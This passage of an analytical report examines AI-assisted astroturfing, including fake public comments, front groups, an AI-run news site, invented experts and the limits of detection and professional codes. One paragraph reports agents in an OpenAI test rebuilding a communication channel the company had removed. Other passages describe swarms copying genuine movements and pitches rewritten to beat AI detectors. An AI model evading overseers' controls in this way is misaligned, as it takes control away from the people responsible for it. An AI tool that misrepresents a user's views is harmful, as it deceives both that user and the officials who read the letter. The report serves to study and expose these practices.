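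Both sides can cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being slow, expensive and unable to test many variations. But more output alone would not have reached the other 99 per cent. The swarm argument depends on agents being able to win followers in communities that would otherwise ignore them, and the experiments so far offer little evidence that they can. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, half of each account's recommended posts came at random from strangers, which in effect gave the campaigners the attention that sceptics think is scarce.

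The sceptics' case is weaker for letters to officials. Voters can scroll past a post, but a legislator's office has to open its mail and an agency has to accept comments. Weiss needed no followers to supply more than half the comments on a federal proposal. The evidence on elections also concerns choices people have often made long in advance, whereas many astroturf campaigns deal with obscure regulations on which most people have no firm view. But officials may come to distrust all letters, as Gary Simrill did in South Carolina, and Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings.

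In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale by October 2026. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and accounts, and models supply translation and volume. Earlier that year, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI coordinated for days and rebuilt their message channel after the company removed it. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the swarm paper, treats this incident in *AI: the swarm is here* as evidence that agents can organise themselves, but not that they have ever manufactured a public consensus.

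### What detection can do

People cannot reliably recognise machine-written text from its style. Weiss's readers could only guess in 2019, and Olejnik and colleagues wrote in 2026 that style alone may no longer be enough to identify it in many ordinary settings. Detection software has also been unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough. The Brennan Center argues that only a highly accurate tool would satisfy the law on federal rulemaking.

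When a model wrote only a small share of the comments, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more human comments than machine-written ones. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were right close to 90 per cent of the time. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 comments, a model wrote 500 of them, and the detector is right about 90 per cent of the time for each kind. It will flag about 450 of the model's comments and 950 that people wrote. If the agency threw out every flagged comment, about two-thirds of those it threw out would be from people. If a model had written half the comments, as in Idaho, only about one flagged comment in ten would be human, but the agency doesn't know the proportion in advance.

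Even a perfect detector would not separate invented citizens from real ones who had help from a chatbot. Researchers have therefore turned from single texts to the behaviour of groups of accounts. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues found large differences between campaigners and ordinary users, on scales where 1 means identical:

| | Campaign accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
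| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.11 |

These gaps look promising, but the campaigners weren't trying to hide, and the ordinary accounts belonged to no organised group. Members of a real residents' association who share talking points and repost each other might look much like the campaigners. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also expect operators to train swarms to copy the patterns of genuine movements. They therefore see detection as a way to make deception harder, and don't expect it to stop deception altogether.

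Olejnik also suggests that excessive consistency might give AI personas away, because his held their views so steadily across topics. This is still a hypothesis. He did not measure how consistent real people are, and another study he cites found that most models are less stable than humans in the values they express.

Platforms also restrict access to the data outside researchers need to look for these patterns. Finding a network of fake accounts doesn't reveal who is paying for it, as the Gupta case showed.

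## AI-written public comments and automated advocacy groups

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Greater Los Angeles, rejected two rules on gas appliances. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a commercial advocacy platform that recruits people to send messages to officials and helps write them. The Los Angeles Times traced the emails through public records, in a story that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests, although California politicians now routinely cite the case as proof that AI can fake public opinion.

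### The air-quality vote

The rules had taken nearly two years to prepare. They would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater, and set sales targets for electric models. The district expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

The rules also threatened a large business, affecting about 10 million appliances. Replacing all of them with new gas models at the initial fees would have cost the industry $500 million to $1 billion. This is a rough estimate because some owners would have switched to electric models, but it shows why somebody might pay for a campaign.

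Public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the emails in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. He said the platform had made "the ultimate difference", according to *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, a press release on CleanTechnica from the environmental group Sierra Club, which supported the rules. When the Times approached him, he called the emails part of "a larger outreach effort". He had reason to exaggerate their effect to the magazine's readers, who might hire him, and to be modest with a reporter.

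Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid or how much. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients, including Sempra, whose subsidiary Southern California Gas openly opposed the rules. Sempra is an obvious suspect, but the firm also represents landlords and other energy interests, and Klink runs a separate firm.

It is also unclear whether CiviClick's software composed every email or only suggested wording that people then edited. The company advertises "artificial intelligence message assistance" for writing individual letters instead of form letters, but it did not reply to the Times.

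The number of senders who consented matters more. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". Twenty thousand messages would be a response rate of about 4 per cent, which a real campaign could conceivably achieve, so the total alone doesn't prove that anyone faked the senders.

The district's cybersecurity staff asked a small sample of senders whether they had written or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about them. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails therefore runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. A hundred replies that split the same way would have narrowed it to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. These ranges are valid only if the people who replied were typical. Someone whose name was stolen is probably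 more likely to answer, and a genuine sender may have forgotten clicking a button.

The district said it had too few responses to reach a firm conclusion. A coalition of local governments still told legislators later that "many" people had denied signing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). It is well established that the sponsor was hidden, but the evidence that public support was invented comes from three people.

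### What else may have decided the vote

People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a few comments on an agenda item. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so they would have passed if two members had switched sides. But the Times quoted no board member who admitted being swayed, and there were other good reasons to vote no.

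The board also faced the threat of a lawsuit. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, a US attorney in California, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The board had reason to take this seriously, because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

Local politics also favoured the opponents. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups objected. The board includes local politicians, who may care more about a neighbouring mayor's opinion than a stranger's email. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. Some wrongly thought the rules would stop them buying gas appliances.

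Nobody can tell from one vote how much each of these causes mattered. Judge-Lord's doubts about the influence of mass comments concerned federal rules and may not apply to a local board. A federal agency expects large numbers of comments on a controversial rule, but a board that normally hears from five people may treat 20,000 emails as new information about what voters want, which would make faking them more valuable.

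### Speak4 in the San Francisco Bay Area

A smaller campaign near San Francisco left better evidence of forgery. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business group Bay Area Council, used the AI platform Speak4 to email board members of the Bay Area Air District. The council's members include the oil companies Chevron and Phillips 66. The emails asked for studies of the economic effects of air rules, which the law already requires the district to carry out.

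The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog critical of fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 used people's names without their consent. "This was forged," one of those people, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper. "I never wrote the letter."

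Ten out of 85 is about 12 per cent, which is a minimum. The Chronicle's findings don't show who forged the emails or whether Speak4's AI was involved. A person could enter a false name just as easily in a web form that doesn't use AI. The coalition has been named, but it is not known who paid for its campaign.

### Requests for an investigation and a new law

In February 2026 environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the CiviClick emails. They also published a tool that lets people search for comments submitted under their names. The tool can find victims, but it cannot show how common forgery was, because most people named as senders will never check.

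CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reports that in March, 22 state and local officials repeated the request, asked that Speak4 be investigated too, and included three more district attorneys among the recipients. None of the five offices is known to have announced an investigation. An investigation may still be under way, since New York's attorney general took about four years to publish findings on the net neutrality comments.

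The legislature acted sooner. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which originally said only that AI systems do not count as "persons" under California's laws on public comments, meetings and records. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) cites the air-quality vote as the reason for the bill. According to Citizen Portal, senators asked how an agency would tell a bot from a resident, and Cabaldon replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties. The Assembly committee noted that no agency treated AI systems as people.

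In June the committee proposed a more useful measure, a ban on knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being had contacted a government agency. The amended bill passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027.

The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), attaches no penalty to the ban. Its scope is also narrow. Suppose four consultants want to influence an air board:

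- The first has an AI write letters and signs them with the names of people who never agreed. This breaks the law.
- The second types the same names onto a form letter by hand. This is not covered, because no AI is involved.
- The third buys letters from a contractor and doesn't ask where the names came from. A prosecutor would struggle to show knowledge, as New York's did with the broadband companies.
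- The fourth sets up a front group whose AI drafts letters for residents who agree to send them. This is allowed, whoever is paying.

The law also protects people who use AI for their own comments, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. That limit would not have stopped the CiviClick campaign, because 20,000 people sending one email each would be well within it.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an official could wrongly decide that a critic was a machine and ignore the comment or records request. Checking would mean questioning people about who they are, although California lets people speak at local meetings under an alias. The law allows agencies to use AI developers' own detection tools, but the Assembly committee describes these as covering images, audio and video, which is little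 help with an email. (California's older bot law doesn't fill the gap, because it covers attempts to influence sales and elections.)

The law doesn't require agencies to screen every comment, which weakens the objection. An agency can check a suspicious batch by contacting a random sample of the senders, as the South Coast staff tried to do.

### Neighbors for Strong Communities

In July 2026 Ashley Smith, of Knoxville, Tennessee, got a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group she had never heard of. It asked her to support the county's licence-plate cameras, supplied by the company Flock, and offered to have an AI draft an email to officials. She noticed that the tool wrote drafts only for people who said they supported the cameras. She wrote her own email opposing them.

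*Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) found that the campaign came from a "partnership" between the group and Flock, neither of which replied to Sledge's questions. The group said on its website that Flock had contributed "experience with public safety technology" and that it had "independently designed and managed" the campaign itself. It is unclear whether Flock also contributed money.

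Refusing to write letters for opponents is ordinary campaigning, since no advocacy group has to help the other side. The text was deceptive because residents reading it would have thought it came from neighbours, and it revealed little about the company's part in the campaign. A critic of Flock told Sledge that "there are no neighbors", but nobody has shown that the people who sent emails were invented. The campaign failed when the county commission voted in August to cancel the Flock contract, although the cameras were already unpopular and the commission may well have cancelled it anyway.

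The group was incorporated in Washington in June and was barely a month old when it texted Smith. Several of its directors had worked as political consultants. By August it was texting Californians about the proposed merger of the film companies Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery, asking them to tell California Attorney General Bonta that his opposition would lead to job losses in the state. Bonta and the attorneys general of other states had sued to block the merger, and in July he had secured an agreement to delay it until June 2027 or a court ruling, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026).

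The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) examined who funded the group. Tanner Kelly, one of its directors, said the group did not disclose its funders but ran the campaign "independently of Paramount". He denied that the campaign was astroturfing and pointed to hundreds of real participants. Warner denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not respond. Critics suspect Paramount because it would benefit, but they have produced no evidence of a payment. Kelly's word "independently" could mean anything from no contact to a donation without instructions.

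Rachel Antell, an archival film producer, entered a statement opposing the merger into the group's AI tool. The tool turned it into a letter to Bonta supporting the merger and invented a personal history for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026). The software came from Influent, a company Kelly founded.

Kelly told Antell that she had found "something that should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards. He also complained that she had knowingly given a contrary answer to see what the system would do. Replying in The Contrarian, she agreed that she had understood what kind of campaign it was, but said others might not. By then the survey had closed and the tool seemed to be gone. She asked the group to warn earlier participants to check their letters, but had seen no such notice on its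 website.

Antell's letter shows how an AI tool can attribute invented views to a real person. She did visit the site, but the opinion and life story in the letter were false. A user who didn't read the letter carefully might send it, and an official who phoned to check would reach a real person who remembered taking part. That kind of check exposed Bonner's forgeries and the net neutrality comments, but it would miss a letter like this unless the official also asked what the person thought.

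The same method has appeared in Ohio, where Cleveland residents received texts from "Sam" about licence-plate readers, with a link to a poll, according to Signal Cleveland. Anyone who clicked "support" could get an AI-written email to send to a council member. The texts used the name of a real organisation, whose staff said that nobody called Sam worked there and that they would take legal action.

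### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, received an interview request from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen wrote for the news site The Wire by Acutus and offered only written questions, many of them loaded. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. A detection program rated 69 per cent of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-written and another 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston found better evidence in the site's code, which anyone could read in a web browser. The code contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's records also showed that its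 automated reviewer had marked 42 articles as needing revision, all of which the operators published.

The site described its work as "independent reporting" and named no owner. Johnston links it to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, on circumstantial but consistent evidence. Only four Twitter posts linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or reposted two of them. One of the site's articles quoted him as an outside source, and several favoured the interests of Novus's clients.

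The link to the AI industry is weaker. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading The Future, a $125 million political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z. Johnston suggests that the fund may be paying for Acutus, and notes that the site's articles on AI repeat the fund's arguments. But only about 15 per cent of the articles were about AI, and Targeted Victory could have hired Novus for other work. Johnston's article includes no reply from Novus, Targeted Victory or OpenAI, and nobody is known to have been penalised.

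The site had a tiny audience, with four Twitter posts in four months, which supports the sceptics who say that attention is harder to get than text is to produce. However, the operators had added files meant to make the site easy for AI systems to read, so they may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its articles. At least one interview request also worked. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, gave the site comments, believing it was the work of "a number of independent journalists".

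### Paid influencers as a comparison

Campaigns can also hide a sponsor behind well-known people. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 X accounts that had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Some of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, while others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Most of the posts gave no hint of payment. In January, Model Republic, which is published by the Midas Project, had reported suspiciously similar posts against a bill to restrict chip exports (Johnston 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*).

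The links in the posts are the evidence connecting them to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. The firm pays people for each click, sign-up or donation they bring in, so it has to know who sent each reader. The links passed through a tracking site that carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, and many ended at addresses containing "urban_legend". One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also invited followers to sign up with the firm.

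This is strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but it doesn't show who hired the firm. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading The Future. The sponsors of the other posts can only be inferred from who would benefit. There were probably several, since the campaigns sometimes contradicted each other and three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment, and no penalty is known.

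The influencers are real people posting under their own names, so the main deception is about who is paying them. They already have an audience, which Acutus never had. A sponsor who wants many readers is probably still better off paying influencers than running an AI news site.

Payment also makes human campaigns easier to trace. A firm that pays by the click has to keep records, and those records exposed Urban Legend. AI personas don't need to be paid, so they leave no payment trail. Acutus was easy to investigate mainly because its operators had left their publishing system open to view, a mistake that a more careful operator would avoid.

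### The cases against the four conditions

Recipients, reporters and public records have exposed all six campaigns, so detection has worked better than one might fear, at least for known campaigns. Proof of who paid has been much harder to get. The table compares each case with the conditions for deterrence in the first section.

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Proof of who paid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
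| CiviClick, Los Angeles | Fraud laws might apply to stolen names; SB 1159 came too late | Staff check, records requests and the consultant's own publicity | None; the consultant would not say | None known |
| Speak4, Bay Area | Same as CiviClick | Records request, then calls to the named senders | Coalition known, its funders not | None known |
| Flock, Knox County | Doubtful if senders agreed to their emails | A suspicious resident, then a reporter | Partnership acknowledged, payment unknown | None known; the county cancelled the contract |
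| Paramount merger | Doubtful; SB 1159 may not cover a real participant's altered views | A user who tested the tool | None; the group keeps its donors secret | None known; the group closed the survey |
| The Wire by Acutus | Unclear; nobody admits to running it | A recipient's suspicion and exposed code | Inferred from clients and online posts | None known |
| Influencers on AI and chips | Unclear for posts about policy | Tracking links | One sponsor named in a labelled advertisement, others inferred | None known |

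## Invented experts and publicists, and how professional bodies responded

In January 2026 Press Gazette, a trade magazine for British journalists, listed more than 50 experts who did not seem to exist. The British press had quoted them in over 1,000 articles. The list, *Named* (Waugh, 2026), leaves out real people who exaggerated their knowledge. Waugh tried to contact every brand on it and invited anyone who thought the list unfair to get in touch.

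Most of these cases are not strictly astroturfing, because the company that wants the publicity usually appears in the article as the fake expert's employer. But they are a good test of professional codes because inventing a spokesperson is plainly dishonest, the trade bodies agree that it is wrong, and the people deceived are journalists, who can investigate and publish what they find. Codes that fail in these cases are unlikely to do better against front groups.

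### Experts who cannot be hired

One of the most successful invented experts was Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychiatrist, who worked for an online sex toy shop and appeared in the British media dozens of times. MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, three related companies that help people find tradesmen, supplied more than 20 experts on subjects from gardening to interior design. None of these experts had a social media profile or, more tellingly, any way for a customer to book them. Press Gazette found more than 500 articles based on MyJobQuote's press releases.

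The companies mainly wanted links. Search engines rank a website partly by which other sites link to it, and a link from a national newspaper counts for a lot. A shop that gives a newspaper advice on mowing the lawn may get a link in return and appear higher in search results for its own products. Waugh thinks several British retailers had hired search-marketing agencies that used fake experts to get such links. The advice doesn't have to persuade anyone, so doubts about whether AI text changes minds hardly matter here.

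Language models make this kind of publicity very cheap to produce. Press Gazette's *Automated PR tool is bombarding UK media with AI-generated content* describes software that scans a client's website, suggests 100 headlines, and writes and distributes press releases. One was headed "Roof expert: 4 home red flags costing £30k". Stories from the tool appeared in the Daily Mail and on GB News, among other outlets.

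The list of 50 showed that the practice existed but not how common it was. To estimate that, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) sampled stories from five newspapers for *Faces of fakery*, with help from NeoMam Studios, a company that campaigns against deceptive publicity. They took the 50 most recent stories in each newspaper that contained phrases such as "expert warns" and checked the experts against company websites and LinkedIn profiles. In 24 of the 250 articles, about one in ten, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named.

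This is not an estimate for the British press as a whole. Waugh and Ponsford chose the Sun, Mail, Mirror, Express and Star because all five had published fakes before, and "expert warns" is the kind of headline this trade produces. The 24 also include people who may exist but are hard to find, and an unnamed "pilot" who advised Mirror readers on when to book flights. But an invented expert with a convincing LinkedIn profile would have passed the check.

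At least one of the method's results was disputed. A relationships commentator for a dating site aimed at married people had appeared in print with a photograph that porn performers also used. The company said that it had not supplied the picture and that she had worked in the business for 14 years. Press Gazette took her off its list.

Jessie Chambers, a much-quoted travel writer, is a clearer case. Her supposed employer, Global Work and Travel, admitted that she was not real but called her a "representative voice" for its staff's knowledge. This is about the best defence of an invented expert, since the advice may be sound and real employees may have checked it. But a reader who sees Chambers's name and AI-generated face will think one experienced traveller is giving her own opinion. The company could have attributed the advice to itself.

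### The publicists at Movchan Agency

Some agencies have also invented publicists. In July 2026 "June Barton", of the firm VectorGuideHQ, emailed a reporter at the technology site Futurism to offer an interview with the founder of RiseGuide, a wellness app. Barton's photograph still had the watermark of a website that generates faces of nonexistent people, and VectorGuideHQ's web address led to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reports that Barton was one of a roster of invented publicists. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 of the names were fake, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026).

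The clients were real, and those who commented said they hadn't known about the practice. This is plausible, because the emails went to journalists and a client would not normally see them. RiseGuide's founder said he would have objected, and a representative of Joi AI, which sells AI romantic partners, said the practice went against the company's values. The clients still benefited, because some pitches led to coverage, reportedly including a New York Post story about Joi AI.

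Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* gives the founder's explanation. Email providers score each sender's domain, the part of the address after the @, and often send messages from low-scoring domains to spam. Movchan said the agency's score had dropped a few months earlier, so it bought "pre-warmed" domains, which a vendor has already used to send mail so that spam filters trust them. "They came with pre-warmed mailboxes with set names and pictures from the vendor," she said, adding that the agency meant to use them only temporarily.

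That may explain where the faces came from, but not why the staff then wrote as those people instead of signing their own names. The dates also raise doubts about the explanation. The freelance journalist Ellen Chang found dozens of the agency's pitches in her inbox, including one from October 2025, nine months before Futurism's report. In that pitch, the fictional sender proposed meeting in Los Angeles about a conference that was in Las Vegas.

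Even if the explanation is true, it shows what false identities are good for. A poor domain score is a kind of penalty for sending mail that recipients don't want, and the agency escaped it by buying new domains. Three other agencies did something similar with less trouble. Waugh (2025), in *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content*, found that Signal The News, Relay The Update and Inform The Audience kept changing their email addresses so that journalists could not block them. (Signal The News denied that the people in its stories were invented.)

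Movchan promised that it would not happen again. The known consequence for the agency was bad publicity. Tech.eu's writer had already published several interviews that came from the agency's ordinary pitches, and could not see why the agency needed fake publicists. That suggests the gain from the deception, *G*, was small, at least for clients with something to say.

### A register and a threat of expulsion

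On 27 January 2026 PRCA and the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), Britain's two main professional bodies for publicists, wrote to journalists' organisations about fake experts. They asked journalists who had doubts about a publicist to check CIPR's register or PRCA's directory. The letter mentioned a complaints process but no penalties. In the accompanying press release, CIPR (2026) added that using fake experts would breach both bodies' codes and "could result in public expulsion".

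PRCA, at least, has carried out such a threat. It expelled Bell Pottinger in 2017 and had earlier expelled Fuel PR over a deceptive case study, an offence close to what the fake experts' promoters did. Public expulsion also avoids the secrecy that made the American code so weak before 2000. Unlike most front-group cases, these cases have a likely complainant, because a journalist embarrassed by quoting a fake psychiatrist has a reason to complain and emails to use as evidence.

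But neither body has announced any action against a member over the fake experts, and in January they did not say whether any of the agencies that Press Gazette exposed were members. Many probably were not. *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* (Waugh, 2026) traces many of the stories to agencies that themselves seem to be fake, with connections to other countries, often in eastern Europe, and these agencies have no membership to lose. Other press releases came directly from the companies that wanted the web links, or from search-marketing firms that may not think of themselves as doing public relations.

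It is hard to say what share of genuine British publicists CIPR and PRCA cover. CIPR has more than 11,000 members, and PRCA has others, with some overlap. CIPR's chief executive, Alastair McCapra, speaks of "tens of thousands" of honest practitioners. CIPR's members would make up about 22 per cent of a profession of 50,000, or 11 per cent of one of 100,000. Either share is far higher than the 0.6 per cent of Burson-Marsteller's staff who belonged to the American society in 2011, but most practitioners would still be outside CIPR.

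The professional bodies' best defence is that the register can be useful without punishing anybody. McCapra argues that every fake source makes the next honest pitch harder. A freelance publicist unknown to a newsroom can point to an entry in the register, and a journalist can check it in a minute. June Barton would have failed that check. The register becomes more valuable as fakes multiply.

However, the register is much better for confirming that a publicist is genuine than for ruling one out. Suppose a newsroom gets one pitch each from 100 honest publicists, 20 of whom are members, and 50 fake ones, none of whom are. Checking the register would confirm 20 pitches as honest. The 50 fakes would then make up 38 per cent of the remaining 130 pitches, up from 33 per cent of the original 150. If the newsroom ignored all non-members, it would avoid the fakes but also lose 80 honest pitches.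 Members benefit from the register, but journalists benefit less unless most honest publicists join.

A register of publicists also doesn't show whether the expert is real. Gerald Bowie, president of the Chartered Institute of Journalists, proposed a kitemark, a visible badge for publicists and experts with checked credentials. *Fake experts, real pressure* (2026), an article in CIPR's magazine Influence about the panel where he spoke, reports a general view that standards alone were not enough. A kitemark would address the right problem, but somebody would have to pay for the checks and withdraw the badge from people who abused it.

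### American guidance on AI

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) published guidance on AI in 2023 and updated it in autumn 2025. PRSA's *Member Mondays Recap* (2026) quotes Michael Cherenson, who as the society's chair in 2009 defended its decision to stop enforcing its code. He said the first version of the guidance was about understanding the technology and the second is about "stewardship". He added that AI is not a moral agent and that responsibility stays with the professional.

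PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*, by a PRSA board member who worked on the update, lists the additions to the guide: a separate section on disclosure, questions to ask AI vendors, a framework for training staff and more on the law. The risks the guide covers include an astroturf campaign in which AI-generated letters deceive legislators about public opinion.

The main rule in PRSA's AI guidance is to disclose AI use that significantly shapes content, decisions or interactions, especially where this could affect trust. Disclosure may be unnecessary when a person has meaningfully shaped the final product. This is sensible for press releases but does little about astroturfing. A front group could put "This content was generated with the use of AI" at the bottom of every letter and still conceal who was paying. PRSA's older advice on front groups deals with the sponsor, so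 a publicist would need to follow both.

The update adds no known penalty, and PRSA largely gave up enforcing its code in 2000. In its September 2026 article on Movchan, PRSA advised agencies to set clear guidelines for using and disclosing AI. It could hardly have punished a British agency, and it would have had almost as little power to punish an American one.

The American Association of Political Consultants has a firmer rule on paper. In May 2023, it announced that its board had voted unanimously to treat deepfakes in political campaigns as a breach of its code (AAPC, 2023). Members cannot avoid the rule by adding a disclaimer, and the association may sanction those who break it. It also made advertisements with deepfakes ineligible for its awards, though a consultant trying to deceive voters would be unlikely to submit one.

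The definition leaves a large gap because it covers only realistic images, video and audio "derived from a person's likeness, voice, or image" and meant to deceive voters. A fake recording of a candidate clearly qualifies. A video of an invented nurse complaining about a hospital tax might not, because her face and voice aren't a real person's. A thousand AI-written letters fall outside the definition altogether. The code's general ban on false and misleading statements might cover both the video and the letters, but it predates AI.

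The association had about 1,600 members in 2023, and no sanction under the policy has become public. Its later work has concentrated on helping campaigns obey the law. AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* reports that 86 per cent of consultants use AI and that 26 states have passed laws on synthetic media. Consultants now have more reason to worry about punishment under those laws than under the association's code.

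### The Abuja Declaration

The most recent attempt at a worldwide standard comes from the Global Alliance for Public Relations and Communication Management, which brings together national associations. The alliance updated its principles for responsible AI and backed them with a "Venice Pledge" in 2025 (Global Alliance, 2026). In November 2026 it ratified the Abuja Declaration at its forum in Nigeria, after collecting more than 1,300 comments from practitioners.

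Downs (2026), in *Abuja Declaration*, summarises its ten principles. Two of them bear directly on invented people:

- An organisation should name the person who signs off on AI work. It is not enough to have "a human in the loop".
- Standards should have "real consequence".

The first would be useful if agencies followed it. A named employee would have had to approve June Barton's emails, and a journalist or client could have asked that person to explain them. An agency would also find it harder to blame a vendor's mailbox settings.

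The second principle calls for real consequences, which PRSA abandoned, but the summary describes no tribunal, fine or expulsion procedure. Downs, who interviewed the board member in charge of the declaration, finds the idea awkward in an unregulated profession. The board member had expected this principle to be the contentious one. The Global Alliance is also badly placed to impose penalties, because its members are associations and it is several steps removed from the people who invent experts.

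African associations have been more direct about the problem. They announced a companion Africa Declaration in July, and *Africa Declares A New Standard For Its Communications Profession* (2026) describes a profession in which "ethical failures carry no professional consequence". The Media Online's *African PR bodies unite behind continent-wide professional standards* (2026) reports that the declaration leaves enforcement to national bodies. That could be effective in countries such as Nigeria and Zambia, which regulate public relations by statute. Comparing hidden campaigns there with those in unregulated neighbouring countries would be a good test of the case for licensing publicists, but neither declaration provides the evidence.

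### Publishers as enforcers

Newspapers can withhold the coverage and links that clients pay for, a penalty no association can impose. Reach, which publishes the Mirror, Express and Star, has built a directory of trusted agencies. Influence's *Reach is building a whitelist of trusted PR agencies* (2026) reports that any of Reach's 1,800 journalists in Britain can vouch for an agency, and that inclusion is free. Reach verifies material from listed agencies faster. Material from anyone else gets extra checks, starting with whether the quoted expert exists. Anyone quoted on health or money gets a further check.

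Reach says this is not a blacklist, but it will remove agencies from the directory. Its chief content officer, David Higgerson, told Waugh and Ponsford that it was also considering blocking all email from the worst offenders' domains. Offenders could get around a block by buying new domains, which are cheap. A list of trusted agencies is harder to evade because a newly invented agency has to persuade a real journalist to vouch for it before it can join.

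Publishers can also reduce the gain from using fake experts. The Sun deleted five of the seven articles that Waugh and Ponsford questioned, which also removed the links. If newspapers did this quickly and regularly, or stopped linking to companies in return for quotes, fake experts would be worth much less to their clients. That would lower *G* in the first section's notation, so the rule would work with less detection and a smaller penalty.

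A trusted list based on past relationships would still have let some fake experts through. Higgerson said that agencies Reach dealt with regularly had passed them on unknowingly, because their own sources had fooled them. Reach has therefore told agencies to check third-party quotes themselves, which puts the duty on firms with something to lose. Influence's *The rise of fake experts is undermining trust in media* (2026) warns that lists without clear criteria may also favour large firms over smaller ones. Higgerson answers that a firm of any size can get a journalist to vouch for it, but a new freelancer may not know any journalists and would get more help from CIPR's register.

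It is too early to tell how well Reach's measures work. Higgerson says they have had a positive effect and that many of the fakes now coming to light are older than the new rules. The February sample doesn't settle this, because it included articles from late 2024 and had no comparison group.

The websites that connect journalists with experts have better figures on how much screening is needed. Pressflow, a British service, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were authentic. The American service Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, according to Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content*. Qwoted's staff deal with 15 or more violations a day and stop about 50 clients a day from signing up. Some of these accounts belong to real people who answer every query with ChatGPT,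 so the figures include more than invented experts.

Qwoted combines human vetting with software that flags suspicious behaviour, such as an expert pitching many times a day. It also tried giving users an AI-text detector, but had to limit publicists' access. Its chief executive, Dan Simon, said bad actors kept rewriting their pitches until the detector scored them as fully human.

Publishers don't always want to check experts closely either. Alex Cassidy, who runs NeoMam Studios, argues that tight deadlines discourage journalists from checking whether an expert is real, which favors the fastest pitch. Free copy about lawns and boilers also fills space that a newspaper would otherwise pay to fill. Publishers have had trouble vetting their own contributors, too. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes another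 Press Gazette investigation, into four freelance writers who had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost and may not exist.

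## AI companies, platforms and disclosure laws as gatekeepers

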